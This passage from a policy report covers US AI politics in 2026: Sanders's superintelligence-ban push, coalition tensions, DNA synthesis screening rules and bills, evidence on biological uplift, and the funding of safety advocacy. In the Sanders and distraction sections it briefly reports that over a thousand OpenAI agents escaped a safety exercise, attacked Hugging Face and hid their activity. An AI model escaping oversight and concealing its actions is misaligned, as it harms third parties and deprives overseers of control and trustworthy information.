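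| Cantwell's framework | Meet federal standards, undergo audits and report incidents | Yes |
| CLAIM Act draft | Pay for harm when their systems act unlawfully | Yes, at the risk of lawsuits |

### How Sanders moved from jobs to extinction

On CNN in December 2025, Sanders warned about what AI would mean for workers. He asked how people would feed their families if machines did everything, and whether Musk, Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Peter Thiel were "staying up nights worrying about working people" (Bowden, *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development*). In February he went to California to meet AI executives, with a particular focus on workers and the economy (VTDigger, *Bernie heads to California to talk AI with tech leaders*, 2026). At an event there he repeated his call for a data center moratorium. Ro Khanna, who appeared with him, warned of a "new gilded age" under technology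 billionaires (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *‘Slow this thing down’*).

Extinction was part of Sanders's case by March. The moratorium bill quotes Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, as putting the chance that AI will "wipe us out" at 10 to 20 percent. The quote is one of ten warnings at the start of the bill, and six of the others are about machines taking people's jobs. But Transformer noted that Sanders spoke about extinction at length when he announced the bill.

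In September he made loss of control his main argument. He pointed to the attack on Hugging Face and wrote that if company leaders admitted they were losing control of their technology, society would be irresponsible to let them make it more advanced. The attack took place in July, too late to have started his concern, but it gave him an example that had already happened.

His opinion of the companies hardly changed in those months. He accused a few billionaires of gambling with workers' incomes in 2025 and with everyone's lives in 2026. He could take up extinction risk without giving up any of his earlier politics, and he wanted the ban without dropping the other issues. When McQue asked about his plans for the new Congress, he said that people feared for their jobs, their privacy, their children's mental health and democracy (*Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*,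 2026).

Sanders made his fullest case on the Senate floor on December 2, 2026, when he called AI a "national emergency." He repeated the same four concerns but said the future of the human race worried him most, according to Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence 'a national emergency' in Senate speech*. He quoted Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic. The speech followed Dario Amodei's announcement that Anthropic was halting development of its most advanced models because it feared people could lose control of them, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026).

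Sanders also answered those who call him alarmist, saying they were asking the public to trust the decency and honesty of the multibillionaires who own the AI companies. This is an argument against letting companies regulate themselves, but it does not establish that AI is likely to escape control. He gave a better reply in the same speech, granting that AI might develop safely without any action by Congress but saying he "would be rather safe than sorry," as Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reported. That argument can hold even if extinction is unlikely, but only if the harm from waiting is bearable. Sanders acknowledged that AI could benefit health care and science, and a pause would delay those benefits.

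Some of Sanders's evidence of public support was about data centers, not superintelligence. He cited a poll in which 70% of Americans opposed AI data centers in their communities, and said that voters in 46 of 47 communities had chosen to halt or limit construction. Those voters may have been thinking of noise and electricity bills. Sanders plans to reintroduce the superintelligence ban in January.

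### Is catastrophic risk a junior partner?

About a week after Sanders introduced the moratorium bill, Transformer argued that people worried about AI catastrophe were "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI. It quoted the policy writer Anton Leicht, who says environmental and labor groups have bigger lobbies and constituencies, so any trade-offs will go against safety advocates.

The partners' demands overlap as long as the aim is to slow the industry down, but they diverge once a company offers concessions. If a developer agreed to hire union electricians at good wages to build a huge data center, construction unions would have a reason to support it. If the developer also paid for new solar plants and recycled its water, environmental groups would have less to object to, but none of these promises would make the models trained there easier to control.

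Safety advocates could also abandon their partners. They might accept new data centers in return for strict federal testing, even if nearby residents still faced noise and higher bills. They would have little reason to join unions in opposing an AI system that was reliably safe but put thousands of office workers out of a job.

Ocasio-Cortez's statement on the moratorium supports Leicht's view. She spoke of "the existential harm AI poses to our society," according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). In AI safety, "existential" usually refers to human extinction, but Transformer observed that she used it for deepfakes, electricity costs and the conduct of the federal immigration agency, ICE. She may succeed Sanders as the leading left-wing populist, and Transformer asked whether concern about safety would last if she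 did. Chuck Schumer's remarks two days after the midterms also support Leicht's view, since he named protecting consumers from the energy costs of data centers among his priorities for 2027.

Progressives and AI safety advocates mistrust each other. Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Sanders, accused established safety groups of "coziness around AI development" and contrasted them with people committed to a pause. A reader who writes about data center politics replied to Transformer that progressives also resented Anthropic for helping to defeat Nida Allam in a House primary in North Carolina. But the reader thought the alliance could work, arguing that people believe Sanders about extinction because he is plainly not advertising AI, and that his attention to environmental complaints makes him more credible. The reader concluded that safety advocates should support some of the left's other demands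 to gain a mass following.

The superintelligence ban is the best evidence against the junior-partner argument. Sanders and Casar ask for nothing on wages, electricity or water in their summary of it, so within six months Sanders had gone from a bill with one safety condition to a bill almost entirely about safety. He also gained allies such as Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, who called for a pause and a ban the day after the midterms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*.

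But Leicht's claim is about trade-offs, and the ban required none. Sanders and Casar could leave out labor and environmental demands because they were not negotiating for votes. If Democratic leaders assemble a package that can pass, they will have to choose which provisions to give up, and unions can threaten them with the loss of far more voters than safety groups can.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

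Some people on the left would prefer that the coalition not take up extinction risk at all. When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause on large AI experiments in March 2023, the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies the harm AI does to workers and minorities, published a reply. The institute dismissed "imaginary 'powerful digital minds'" and asked people to worry about companies exploiting others, centralizing power and increasing inequality. Fast Company's *Chuck Schumer's effort to 'get ahead of' AI*, which quoted the reply, reported a similar fear among people in talks with Schumer's staff that spring. They thought Congress was so preoccupied with distant threats that it was overlooking biased algorithms in policing, health care and school admissions.

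The AI Civil Rights Act, which Senators Ed Markey, Cory Booker and Elizabeth Warren reintroduced in December 2025, would address those harms. According to MeriTalk's *AI Civil Rights Act Returns as GOP Weighs Another Moratorium*, developers would have to evaluate systems that help decide matters such as hiring, medical care and criminal justice, and an independent auditor would examine a system before its release if harm was plausible. The case for the bill does not depend on the risk of biological misuse or loss of control. Yvette Clarke of New York, one of its House sponsors, told McQue in November 2026 that she wanted rules on how AI companies use people's data.

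The charge of distraction combines several claims. One is that attention to extinction uses up time that Congress could spend on discrimination, but the record gives this little support. At Blumenthal's 2023 hearing, senators asked mostly about jobs, elections and other familiar harms. The first version of the AI Civil Rights Act and the Romney group's bill on extreme risks both died in committee in 2024.

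Another objection to Sanders's position, which Axios mentions, is that predictions of doom are a form of advertising, because a product that might end the world must be worth a great deal of money. But a company has nothing to gain from a law that would dissolve it, and several employees of AI developers endorsed the ban. One of them, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, said the current path would most likely lead to "an existential catastrophe for humanity." The objection still has some force while the ban has no prospect of passing, since executives can impress investors with the danger at little risk to themselves.

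A limited loss of control has already harmed an identifiable victim. In the Hugging Face attack, over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped a safety exercise and tried to hide what they were doing. The claim that the danger is imaginary is now harder to defend than it was in 2023.

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in Trump's White House, has a less charitable explanation for the left's doubts. He suggests that some people see the technology industry as vapid and superficial, and would have to give up this view if they accepted that AI can change the world. He may be right about some of them, but their motives for doubting forecasts about AI do not make those forecasts more accurate.

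The two camps could share some legislation, since Markey's bill and Cantwell's framework both rely on independent audits before release. But an auditor who can tell whether a hiring program turns away Black applicants may not know how to test whether a model will resist being shut down, and a small agency would have to decide which kind of auditor to hire.

### Why other Democrats hold back

Many Democrats want rules for AI without appearing to be against it. NOTUS removed about a dozen Democrats from its list of members critical of AI after their offices objected to the label. Zoe Lofgren of California, who opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and wants to chair the House Science Committee, promises "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation." Schumer's spokeswoman talked about dealing with serious risks while "keeping America at the forefront of innovation," according to WFTV's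 *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

These members argue that a pause would stop useful research along with dangerous research, and would bind American companies before any other country had agreed to stop. Cantwell's approach would hold companies accountable for how their models perform in tests, without requiring anyone to define superintelligence. A pause could also be expensive. Technology shares fell sharply two days after the midterms, partly because investors feared the new Congress would slow AI development and partly because they doubted the industry's spending would pay off. A party that had just won control would not want voters to blame it for losses in their retirement accounts.

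Supporters of a ban answer that an audit is of limited use if nobody knows how to make a sufficiently powerful system safe. A failed test before release might also come too late, because the dangerous model would already exist inside the company. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation.

Institutional interests also matter. A Department of Artificial Intelligence would take over work from agencies that existing committees oversee, and the Democrats about to chair those committees are writing their own AI bills. Ron Wyden of Oregon, who will chair the Finance Committee, was cautious even about John Hickenlooper's milder idea of a select committee on AI, saying he would "want to see the specifics."

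A Democratic senator who wants a law in 2027 has a reason to keep it modest, because it needs enough votes to overcome a filibuster. A senator who expects Trump to veto any serious bill loses little by asking for a ban, and she may influence the party's next presidential candidate. Several possible contenders for 2028 released AI plans in September, including Governor Wes Moore of Maryland. Sanders does not treat his bill as a campaign document, however. He told McQue that Trump might still be persuadable on AI safety, because "he changes his mind every day."

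## Has biological risk had a different politics from loss of control?

Biological misuse has divided the parties less than loss of control has, at least when the proposed measures apply to companies that make DNA. Presidents Biden and Trump both ordered officials to strengthen DNA synthesis screening, and members of both parties have sponsored bills on it, but Congress has not made screening compulsory. Proposals to put duties on AI developers have been part of the wider fight over regulation, even when they address the threat of biological weapons.

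### How screening works and where it fails

A researcher who needs a gene can send its sequence to a DNA company as a text file and receive the DNA by mail. A company that screens orders compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. It also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the material. It then fills, delays or rejects the order, as ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains. If a university vaccine team orders part of a viral gene, the screening software may flag it, and an employee can confirm the team's laboratory and purpose before shipping. The company can refuse the same order from a stranger with no laboratory and report it to the FBI.

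No federal law makes companies do this for every customer. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to a few DNA makers that began screening voluntarily more than 20 years ago. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to order a short, harmless fragment of the smallpox genome. Five firms formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening procedure.

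Screening coverage is still uneven. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that outsiders can identify screening at only a small fraction of the more than 700 known providers worldwide. Some of the others may screen without advertising it. But the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington research group, cites several studies in which testers showed that a determined buyer could get hazardous sequences from providers that screen badly or not at all.

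Cost is part of the problem, because screening orders carefully requires staff that a less careful rival doesn't pay for. In 2009 two of the largest DNA makers proposed a cheaper check that compared orders with a set list, without human review. Critics called it less effective, and the companies withdrew the plan within months, according to Epstein and colleagues.

Split orders are a second gap. If a customer divides a sequence among several companies, each sees only a piece that looks harmless unless they share information. Benchtop synthesizers are another gap, because they let customers make DNA in their own laboratories and avoid the checks at DNA companies.

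AI could widen these gaps, because software that looks for known sequences may miss a new one with the same function. In an October 2025 study in *Science*, Wittmann and colleagues used AI tools to redesign proteins of concern on a computer and found that existing screening software missed some of the redesigned versions. They worked with the software's makers on an update that caught most of them.

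### From Amodei's warning to Biden's framework

On July 25, 2023, Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Senate subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal about a six-month study his company had done with biosecurity specialists. The study found that AI models could supply some of the expert knowledge needed for a biological weapon, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei warned that within two to three years models might supply all the missing knowledge, which would let many more people attempt a large attack. He described this as a medium-term danger and said that AI systems that might threaten humanity on their own were further off. His proposals focused on his own industry. He called for better protection against theft, tests and audits of powerful models, and more federal money for measuring what models can do.

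Senators Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, proposed a much milder response that month. They introduced a bill to have the health department assess whether AI could help someone develop a pathogen or biological weapon. A companion bill would have had the department plan for the public health consequences. Neither bill would have required anything of AI companies.

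Markey and Budd also sponsored separate bills on DNA synthesis. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) lists John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, as Budd's partner and Representative Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, as Markey's. All of these bills died when that Congress ended.

Biden's executive order of October 2023 led to the first federal requirement for screening DNA synthesis orders. It directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write screening standards, which the office published on April 29, 2024. Researchers with federal life sciences funding would have to buy synthetic DNA and the benchtop machines that make it only from providers that met the standards, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR). A president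 can attach such conditions to grants without a new law, but they don't apply to laboratories that take no federal money.

*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes rules that were to take effect in two stages. From April 2025, providers would check sequences of 200 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, against official lists of dangerous agents. From October 2026, they would check sequences as short as 50 nucleotides, look for dangerous functions as well as known agents, and try to detect split orders. Representative Brownley's office (2024) published a letter in which members of Congress asked for twice-yearly confidential reports on stress tests, including attempts by outsiders to buy dangerous sequences.

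### Trump's replacement

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which left it unclear whether the screening standards still applied. On May 5 he signed executive order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the standards and add ways to enforce them. It also called for a strategy to extend screening to research that isn't federally funded. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the conservative American Enterprise Institute (AEI), cites this provision with approval.

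The AI Action Plan that July again recommended that everyone with federal research funding use DNA providers that screen orders, and that the government enforce this rather than rely on companies' assurances. It also called for DNA providers to share data on suspicious customers. Trump's officials were asking for more on this subject than Biden's had, even as they removed most of Biden's other AI policy.

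But they missed their deadlines by a wide margin.

| Policy | Due | Issued | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's screening standards | April 27, 2024 | April 29, 2024 | 2 days |
| Trump's policy on high-risk pathogen research | September 2, 2025 | July 20, 2026 | More than 10 months |
| Trump's screening policy | August 3, 2025 | November 5, 2026 | 15 months |

In June 2026 Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, wrote to OSTP's director that more than 400 days had passed and it was still unclear whether a new framework existed. He asked whether current oversight was enough and what new powers OSTP might need from Congress (Senator Ossoff's office, 2026).

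Companies also couldn't be sure which rules applied in the meantime. Epstein and colleagues say Trump's order countermanded the 2024 requirements. Yet a lawyer advising the industry still expected the second stage of those requirements to begin on October 13, 2026, and complained that the promised guidance had not appeared (Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*). Mehta and Hopkins mention staff and budget cuts that stalled biosecurity work at the health department, while in ChinaTalk's view the administration simply stopped paying attention to the subject. Either could explain a delay of months even if nobody in the White House opposed screening.

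The new DNA screening policy came out two days after the midterms. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes it as stricter than Biden's in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Suppliers to federally funded researchers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check their customers and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop DNA synthesis machines must refuse any job that approved software has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from further funding for up to five years.

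The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and even then it will cover only people who receive federal money. An estimated 25% of US research on human pathogens receives none, and a person planning an attack is unlikely to have federal funding. The policy can still help indirectly, because a supplier that wants university customers may find it easier to screen everyone, but a supplier that sells only to private buyers has no such reason.

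### The Cotton–Klobuchar bill

Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, have proposed a bill to cover the rest of the market. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) went to the Commerce Committee on January 29. Mehta and Hopkins call it the first bipartisan bill to require screening by private companies.

The Commerce Department would have a year to write binding rules for anyone who sells synthetic DNA, or the machines that make it, to people in the United States. Providers would check sequences and customers. They would submit information about potentially dangerous orders to a shared system that could spot split orders without exposing customers' data. Auditors would test companies without notice by posing as bad customers. A court could order an organization that broke the rules to pay up to $750,000, and an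 individual up to $500,000.

The bill also addresses concerns about burdening science. Universities with good records could get faster reviews, plainly harmless products would be exempt from customer checks, and officials would have to update the rules at least every two years. Senator Cotton said in his office's announcement, *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026), that American biotechnology should neither fall into the wrong hands nor "be hamstrung by outdated federal policies."

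The text of the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act does not mention artificial intelligence. Its sponsors argue that gene synthesis is becoming more sophisticated and easier to obtain, that the United States could lose its lead in biotechnology to foreign adversaries, and that authority is scattered among agencies. According to *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* (Evans, Lim and Jeffery, 2026), the bill grew partly out of the work of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created. AI safety advocates made the connection to AI. In *Cotton, Klobuchar Intro Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*, Rocco endorsed the bill for Americans for Responsible Innovation as a response to AI that makes dangerous sequences easier to design.

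That silence probably helps the bill. A senator who considers AI overhyped can vote for it, and so can one who opposes any new duty on AI developers. The bill also does not preempt state law, so it avoids the dispute that has divided Republicans. Because members can support the bill for other reasons, sponsoring it is weak evidence that they worry about biological misuse of AI in particular.

### What evidence do lawmakers have?

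Ossoff's letter shows the kind of evidence a senator's office might rely on. It cites a 2022 study in which researchers retrained a drug-discovery model to propose toxic molecules, the 2025 work on redesigned proteins, and an open letter from AI executives. The first two concern specialist tools that produce designs on a computer, and neither measures whether a chatbot helps an untrained person do anything in a laboratory.

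In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues tested whether AI models help novices with biology lab work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models, and gave them tasks that together imitate the steps of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

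The trial is evidence against the claim that the models of mid-2025 made novices dangerous. But with only nine successes in total, it could not rule out that AI had roughly doubled a small success rate. People with AI also did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, though those small differences could be due to chance. The trial took place in the summer of 2025, at the start of the period in which Amodei had expected the missing pieces to be filled in, and developers have released much stronger models since.

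Other evidence is more worrying but less direct. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter published by the Foundation for American Innovation, states that AI systems now outperform virologists on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own fields. In the 2025 Virology Capabilities Test, for instance, OpenAI's o3 model answered 43.8% of such questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1%. Answering a written question about a failed experiment is easier than making the experiment work, which may be why the same models helped Hong's novices so little.

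In their own findings, developers mostly report what they cannot rule out. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that several companies had released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed the open letter, which describes the evidence on present danger as "genuinely mixed."

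Lawmakers are also probably reading old results. At a 2025 roundtable described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), one participant said that research shaping policy that year had come out in 2024 and used models from 2022. Staff from the offices of Chuck Schumer and Representative Chrissy Houlahan, both Democrats, attended the event, which the Future of Life Institute funded. A supporter of light regulation could cite the trial as a reason to wait, and a supporter of strict rules could answer that a study will always arrive after the models it tested are out of date.

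The case for screening does not depend on whether AI gives uplift, because a trained biologist with bad intentions would need to obtain the material either way. The signers point out that scientists and governments recognized that case decades ago.

### Is biological risk less partisan?

Congress has never held a recorded floor vote on a DNA screening bill, so the best available evidence of party differences is who sponsored these bills.

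| Bill | Year | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bills on AI and biological threats | 2023 | Markey | Budd |
| Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act | 2023 | Hickenlooper | Budd |
| Securing Gene Synthesis Act | 2023 | Markey, Eshoo | None |
| Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act | 2024 | Caraveo | McCormick |
| The same title, reintroduced | 2025 | Salinas | McCormick |
| Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act | 2026 | Klobuchar | Cotton |

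Only one of these lacked a Republican lead sponsor. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026) lists another bipartisan bill, which went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on August 31, 2026. It may be the same as a narrower House bill that ChinaTalk mentions, from Texas Republican August Pfluger and Houlahan.

Still, only three Republicans appear in the table. Loss of control also has bipartisan sponsors. In 2025, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley introduced a bill to have the Energy Department test advanced AI for loss of control and other dangers. Having a sponsor from each party shows that members of both can take up an issue, but it doesn't show that both parties support it.

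The behavior of presidents is better evidence. Trump called warnings that AI could destroy humanity a hoax, but he has never said anything similar about engineered pathogens, and he signed an order demanding stricter screening. Republicans could support Cotton's bill without breaking with him. Democrats did not accuse Trump of going too far on screening, and Ossoff complained that he was too slow.

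The parties agree less when the duty falls on AI developers. Biden's order required developers to report whether their models could help with biological weapons. Trump abolished that requirement and has not restored it. Mitt Romney's bill would have had officials review the most capable models for biological and other weapons risks, but only five senators backed it. Trump's June 2026 order on testing frontier models leaves biology out, although both parties say they fear biological weapons.

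#### The COVID-19 dispute

Many Republicans came to biosecurity through the argument over where COVID-19 began. They suspect that the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, China, that had received US research money. US intelligence agencies have reached different conclusions, mostly with low confidence. In March 2023 the House voted 419–0 for Hawley's Senate bill to declassify intelligence on the virus's origin. The parties agreed much less on whom to blame, and Republicans have concentrated on American health officials who funded or defended such research.

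Order 14292 comes from that argument. Most of it deals with gain-of-function research, experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger abilities, and in it Trump criticized the Biden administration for funding risky work in the US and China. One section covers DNA screening. According to Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026), the policy that followed in July 2026 restricts dangerous gain-of-function research and some international research.

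Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, wrote that some categories of research are "too risky to pursue," as quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Scientists have worried that broad restrictions could also stop work on vaccines. The government answers in ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that it does not intend to impede basic research or prohibit medical countermeasures.

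The dispute has helped biosecurity in one respect. A Republican who distrusts most regulation can support strict rules on high-risk research because they apply to government-funded scientists. Rand Paul of Kentucky, one of the Senate's most libertarian members, has proposed an independent board with power to block federal funding for such research. No comparable event has given conservatives a reason to care about loss of control.

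But the belief that the last pandemic came from a careless government grant also draws attention toward grants and public laboratories, and away from private DNA buyers and AI companies. Trump's officials finished the research policy more than three months before the screening policy, although the screening policy had the earlier deadline. The order may also have caused delays, because it required officials to replace Biden's standards just as they were coming into use.

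#### A rule that other companies would pay for

People who disagree on most other questions of AI policy signed the June 2026 letter. They included Sam Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis; Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the skeptical book *AI Snake Oil*; Gerald Parker, a former White House biosecurity director; and Alex Tabarrok, who holds a chair at the Mercatus Center, which had attacked Biden's reporting duty. Josh Wentzel of the Foundation for American Innovation, which helped organize the letter, called its demand "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial," according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Fortune*.

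The demand also puts little burden on AI development, ChinaTalk observes, because most of it falls on DNA providers. An executive who wants to appear responsible, or who would rather Congress regulated some other industry, has a good reason to sign. OpenAI went further in September 2026 and endorsed three bipartisan bills on biology and data, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Bills in US Congress on AI and biological weapon threats*. One of them, the Web of Biological Data Act, shares its name with a proposal from the biotechnology commission to give researchers better data, which would also be useful to AI companies.

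Self-interest doesn't explain everything, though. At the same time, OpenAI backed a provision in another bill that would require leading AI companies, including OpenAI, to accept independent evaluators. Amodei asked Congress to regulate his own industry when he first raised the danger in 2023.

DNA makers have a clearer interest in a screening mandate. The large ones already screen orders, so a mandate would add little to their costs and impose new ones on rivals who don't. Yandle's bootleggers wanted a law for similar reasons. In The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, the head of a DNA company asks for a single federal standard with audits and penalties, and warns that a patchwork of state rules would be easy to avoid. Mehta and Hopkins accept that large firms could use the rules to entrench themselves. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) replies that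 free screening software is available to small firms, and that uniform standards would work against regulatory capture. But small firms would still have to pay someone to investigate the orders the software flags.

#### Little attention from voters

Biological misuse gets little public attention compared with jobs, children or data centers, and no member asked about it at the June 2025 House hearing. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable blamed slow progress partly on a lack of champions and on responsibilities split among agencies.

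Low attention may be keeping the issue bipartisan. If few voters care, a party leader gains little by attacking the other side's position, so voters don't hear the partisan cues that would divide them. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that organized business tends to win on issues the public ignores. Screening only partly fits his theory. Business wants it and hardly anyone campaigns against it, but senators can leave a screening bill in committee without much risk to their seats.

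### Has agreement produced binding law?

By mid-November 2026, neither the Senate bill nor H.R. 10197 had become law, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative was asking their sponsors to merge them and aim for passage early in the next Congress. Both bills expire with the current Congress in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the legislation. For now, the main federal requirement is Trump's funding condition, which a later president can withdraw, and NIST's part in it depends on Congress funding it.

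A few narrower laws exist. Federal rules control who may possess the genetic material of certain dangerous viruses. A 2022 California statute covers DNA purchases by the state's public universities, and legislators in California and New York have introduced broader screening bills. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, still lists the lack of a binding rule for all private providers among the major gaps in US defenses.

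Congress has legislated on synthesis itself once. In 2004, two years after scientists built poliovirus from synthetic DNA, it made unauthorized synthesis of the smallpox virus a crime punishable by 25 years to life in prison. DNA makers disliked the law because its definition was so broad that they feared committing a serious felony by filling an innocent order. It passed as a section of a much larger intelligence reform bill, so few members had to consider it separately. Supporters of screening could likewise add a provision to the annual defense authorization, where a measure with little organized opposition has a better chance than as a separate bill.

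## Who organizes and funds the advocacy?

About a dozen nonprofits do most of the organized lobbying and campaigning on biological misuse and loss of control. Some want AI developers to test their models and publish safety plans, while others want governments to ban superintelligence. A few wealthy donors pay for much of this work, and opponents cite those donors as a reason to distrust it.

### The groups and their donors

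| Group | Main demand | Main audience |
|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) | Testing, transparency, room for state laws | Congress |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Testing and security for frontier AI | Congress, state legislatures |
| Encode | Published safety plans, protection of children | State legislatures, Congress |
| Secure AI Project | Published safety plans | State legislatures |
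| Future of Life Institute | No superintelligence until it is safe and the public agrees | The public, religious leaders, officials of both parties |
| ControlAI | A ban on superintelligence | Legislators in Britain and the United States |
| PauseAI | A treaty to pause development | The public, through protests |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | An international halt | The public, members of Congress |
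| Alliance for Secure AI | Caution and guardrails | Conservative voters and media |
| AI Policy Network | Government preparation for AGI | Congress, especially Republicans |
| Federation of American Scientists | More technical expertise in government | Congress, federal agencies |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative | DNA synthesis screening for every customer | Governments, DNA makers |
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Stronger biosecurity rules | Health and security officials |

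Some people work both for groups that favor testing AI and for groups that favor banning it. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* describes Irreplaceable, a student campaign that wants AI paused and put under public control. One of the campaign's strategists also works for the Center for AI Safety. Irreplaceable offered organizers $2,000 a week to prepare walkouts at more than 100 colleges, and its website lists no donors.

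Tax filings show a group's revenue more readily than its donors. ARI, a 501(c)(4) group, had revenue of $502,000 in 2023 and $5.2 million in 2024, according to Lucidodata's *AMERICANS FOR RESPONSIBLE INNOVATION LTD*. Impala, a nonprofit database with machine-written summaries, lists the Open Philanthropy Action Fund as ARI's main funder, at $16.8 million. That is about three times ARI's revenue for those two years combined, so the figure may include later grants or may be wrong. The fund is an affiliate of Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, through which Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give away much of their fortune.

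The Secure AI Project doesn't disclose its donors, but its leader, Nick Beckstead, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, as the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) reported. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, said in 2023 that most of the group's money came from the philanthropies of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. The Future of Life Institute got most of its wealth from Ethereum network co-creator Vitalik Buterin, who in 2021 gave it cryptocurrency then worth more than $600 million.

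The biosecurity organizations are older. The Johns Hopkins center dates from 1998, and CNN founder Ted Turner and former Democratic senator Sam Nunn set up the Nuclear Threat Initiative in 2001. Open Philanthropy has funded biosecurity work at both.

### How much does industry spend?

Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). ARI, a leading safety group, spent about half as much ($2.81 million) in almost two years, from April 2024 to January 2026, according to the lobbying tracker Legis1.

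Frontier developers' lobbying spending is growing quickly from a smaller base. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $1.6 million in the first quarter and OpenAI spent $1 million. By the third quarter Anthropic had reached $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, while the chipmaker Nvidia reported $2.15 million.

Those three figures add up to $5.79 million, but Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) gives a combined total of about $7.5 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the discrepancy to different definitions of lobbying. Nvidia used the tax code's definition, while OpenAI and Anthropic used the lobbying law's, so their figures aren't strictly comparable.

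Totals for the whole economy are far larger. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that 91 of the 100 organizations with the most lobbyists working on AI that year were companies or their trade groups. The US Chamber of Commerce led with 91 lobbyists, ahead of Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55.

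These totals overstate what companies spend to resist rules about catastrophic risks. Public Citizen included any disclosure that mentioned AI, and Intuit, which makes tax software, ranked fourth. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta's lobbyists worked on children's safety, privacy and energy, among other subjects, while Anthropic's worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards (Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026)).

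More of the money opposes AI regulation than supports it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI overstated the imbalance when he told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation." Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which favors stricter AI rules, although Anthropic earmarked the gift for purposes other than federal elections.

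A small lobbying budget also goes much further in a state capital than in Washington. Encode and the Secure AI Project together spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying in Nebraska between January and mid-March 2026, a sum the Washington Examiner called considerable for a state campaign.

### Working with both parties

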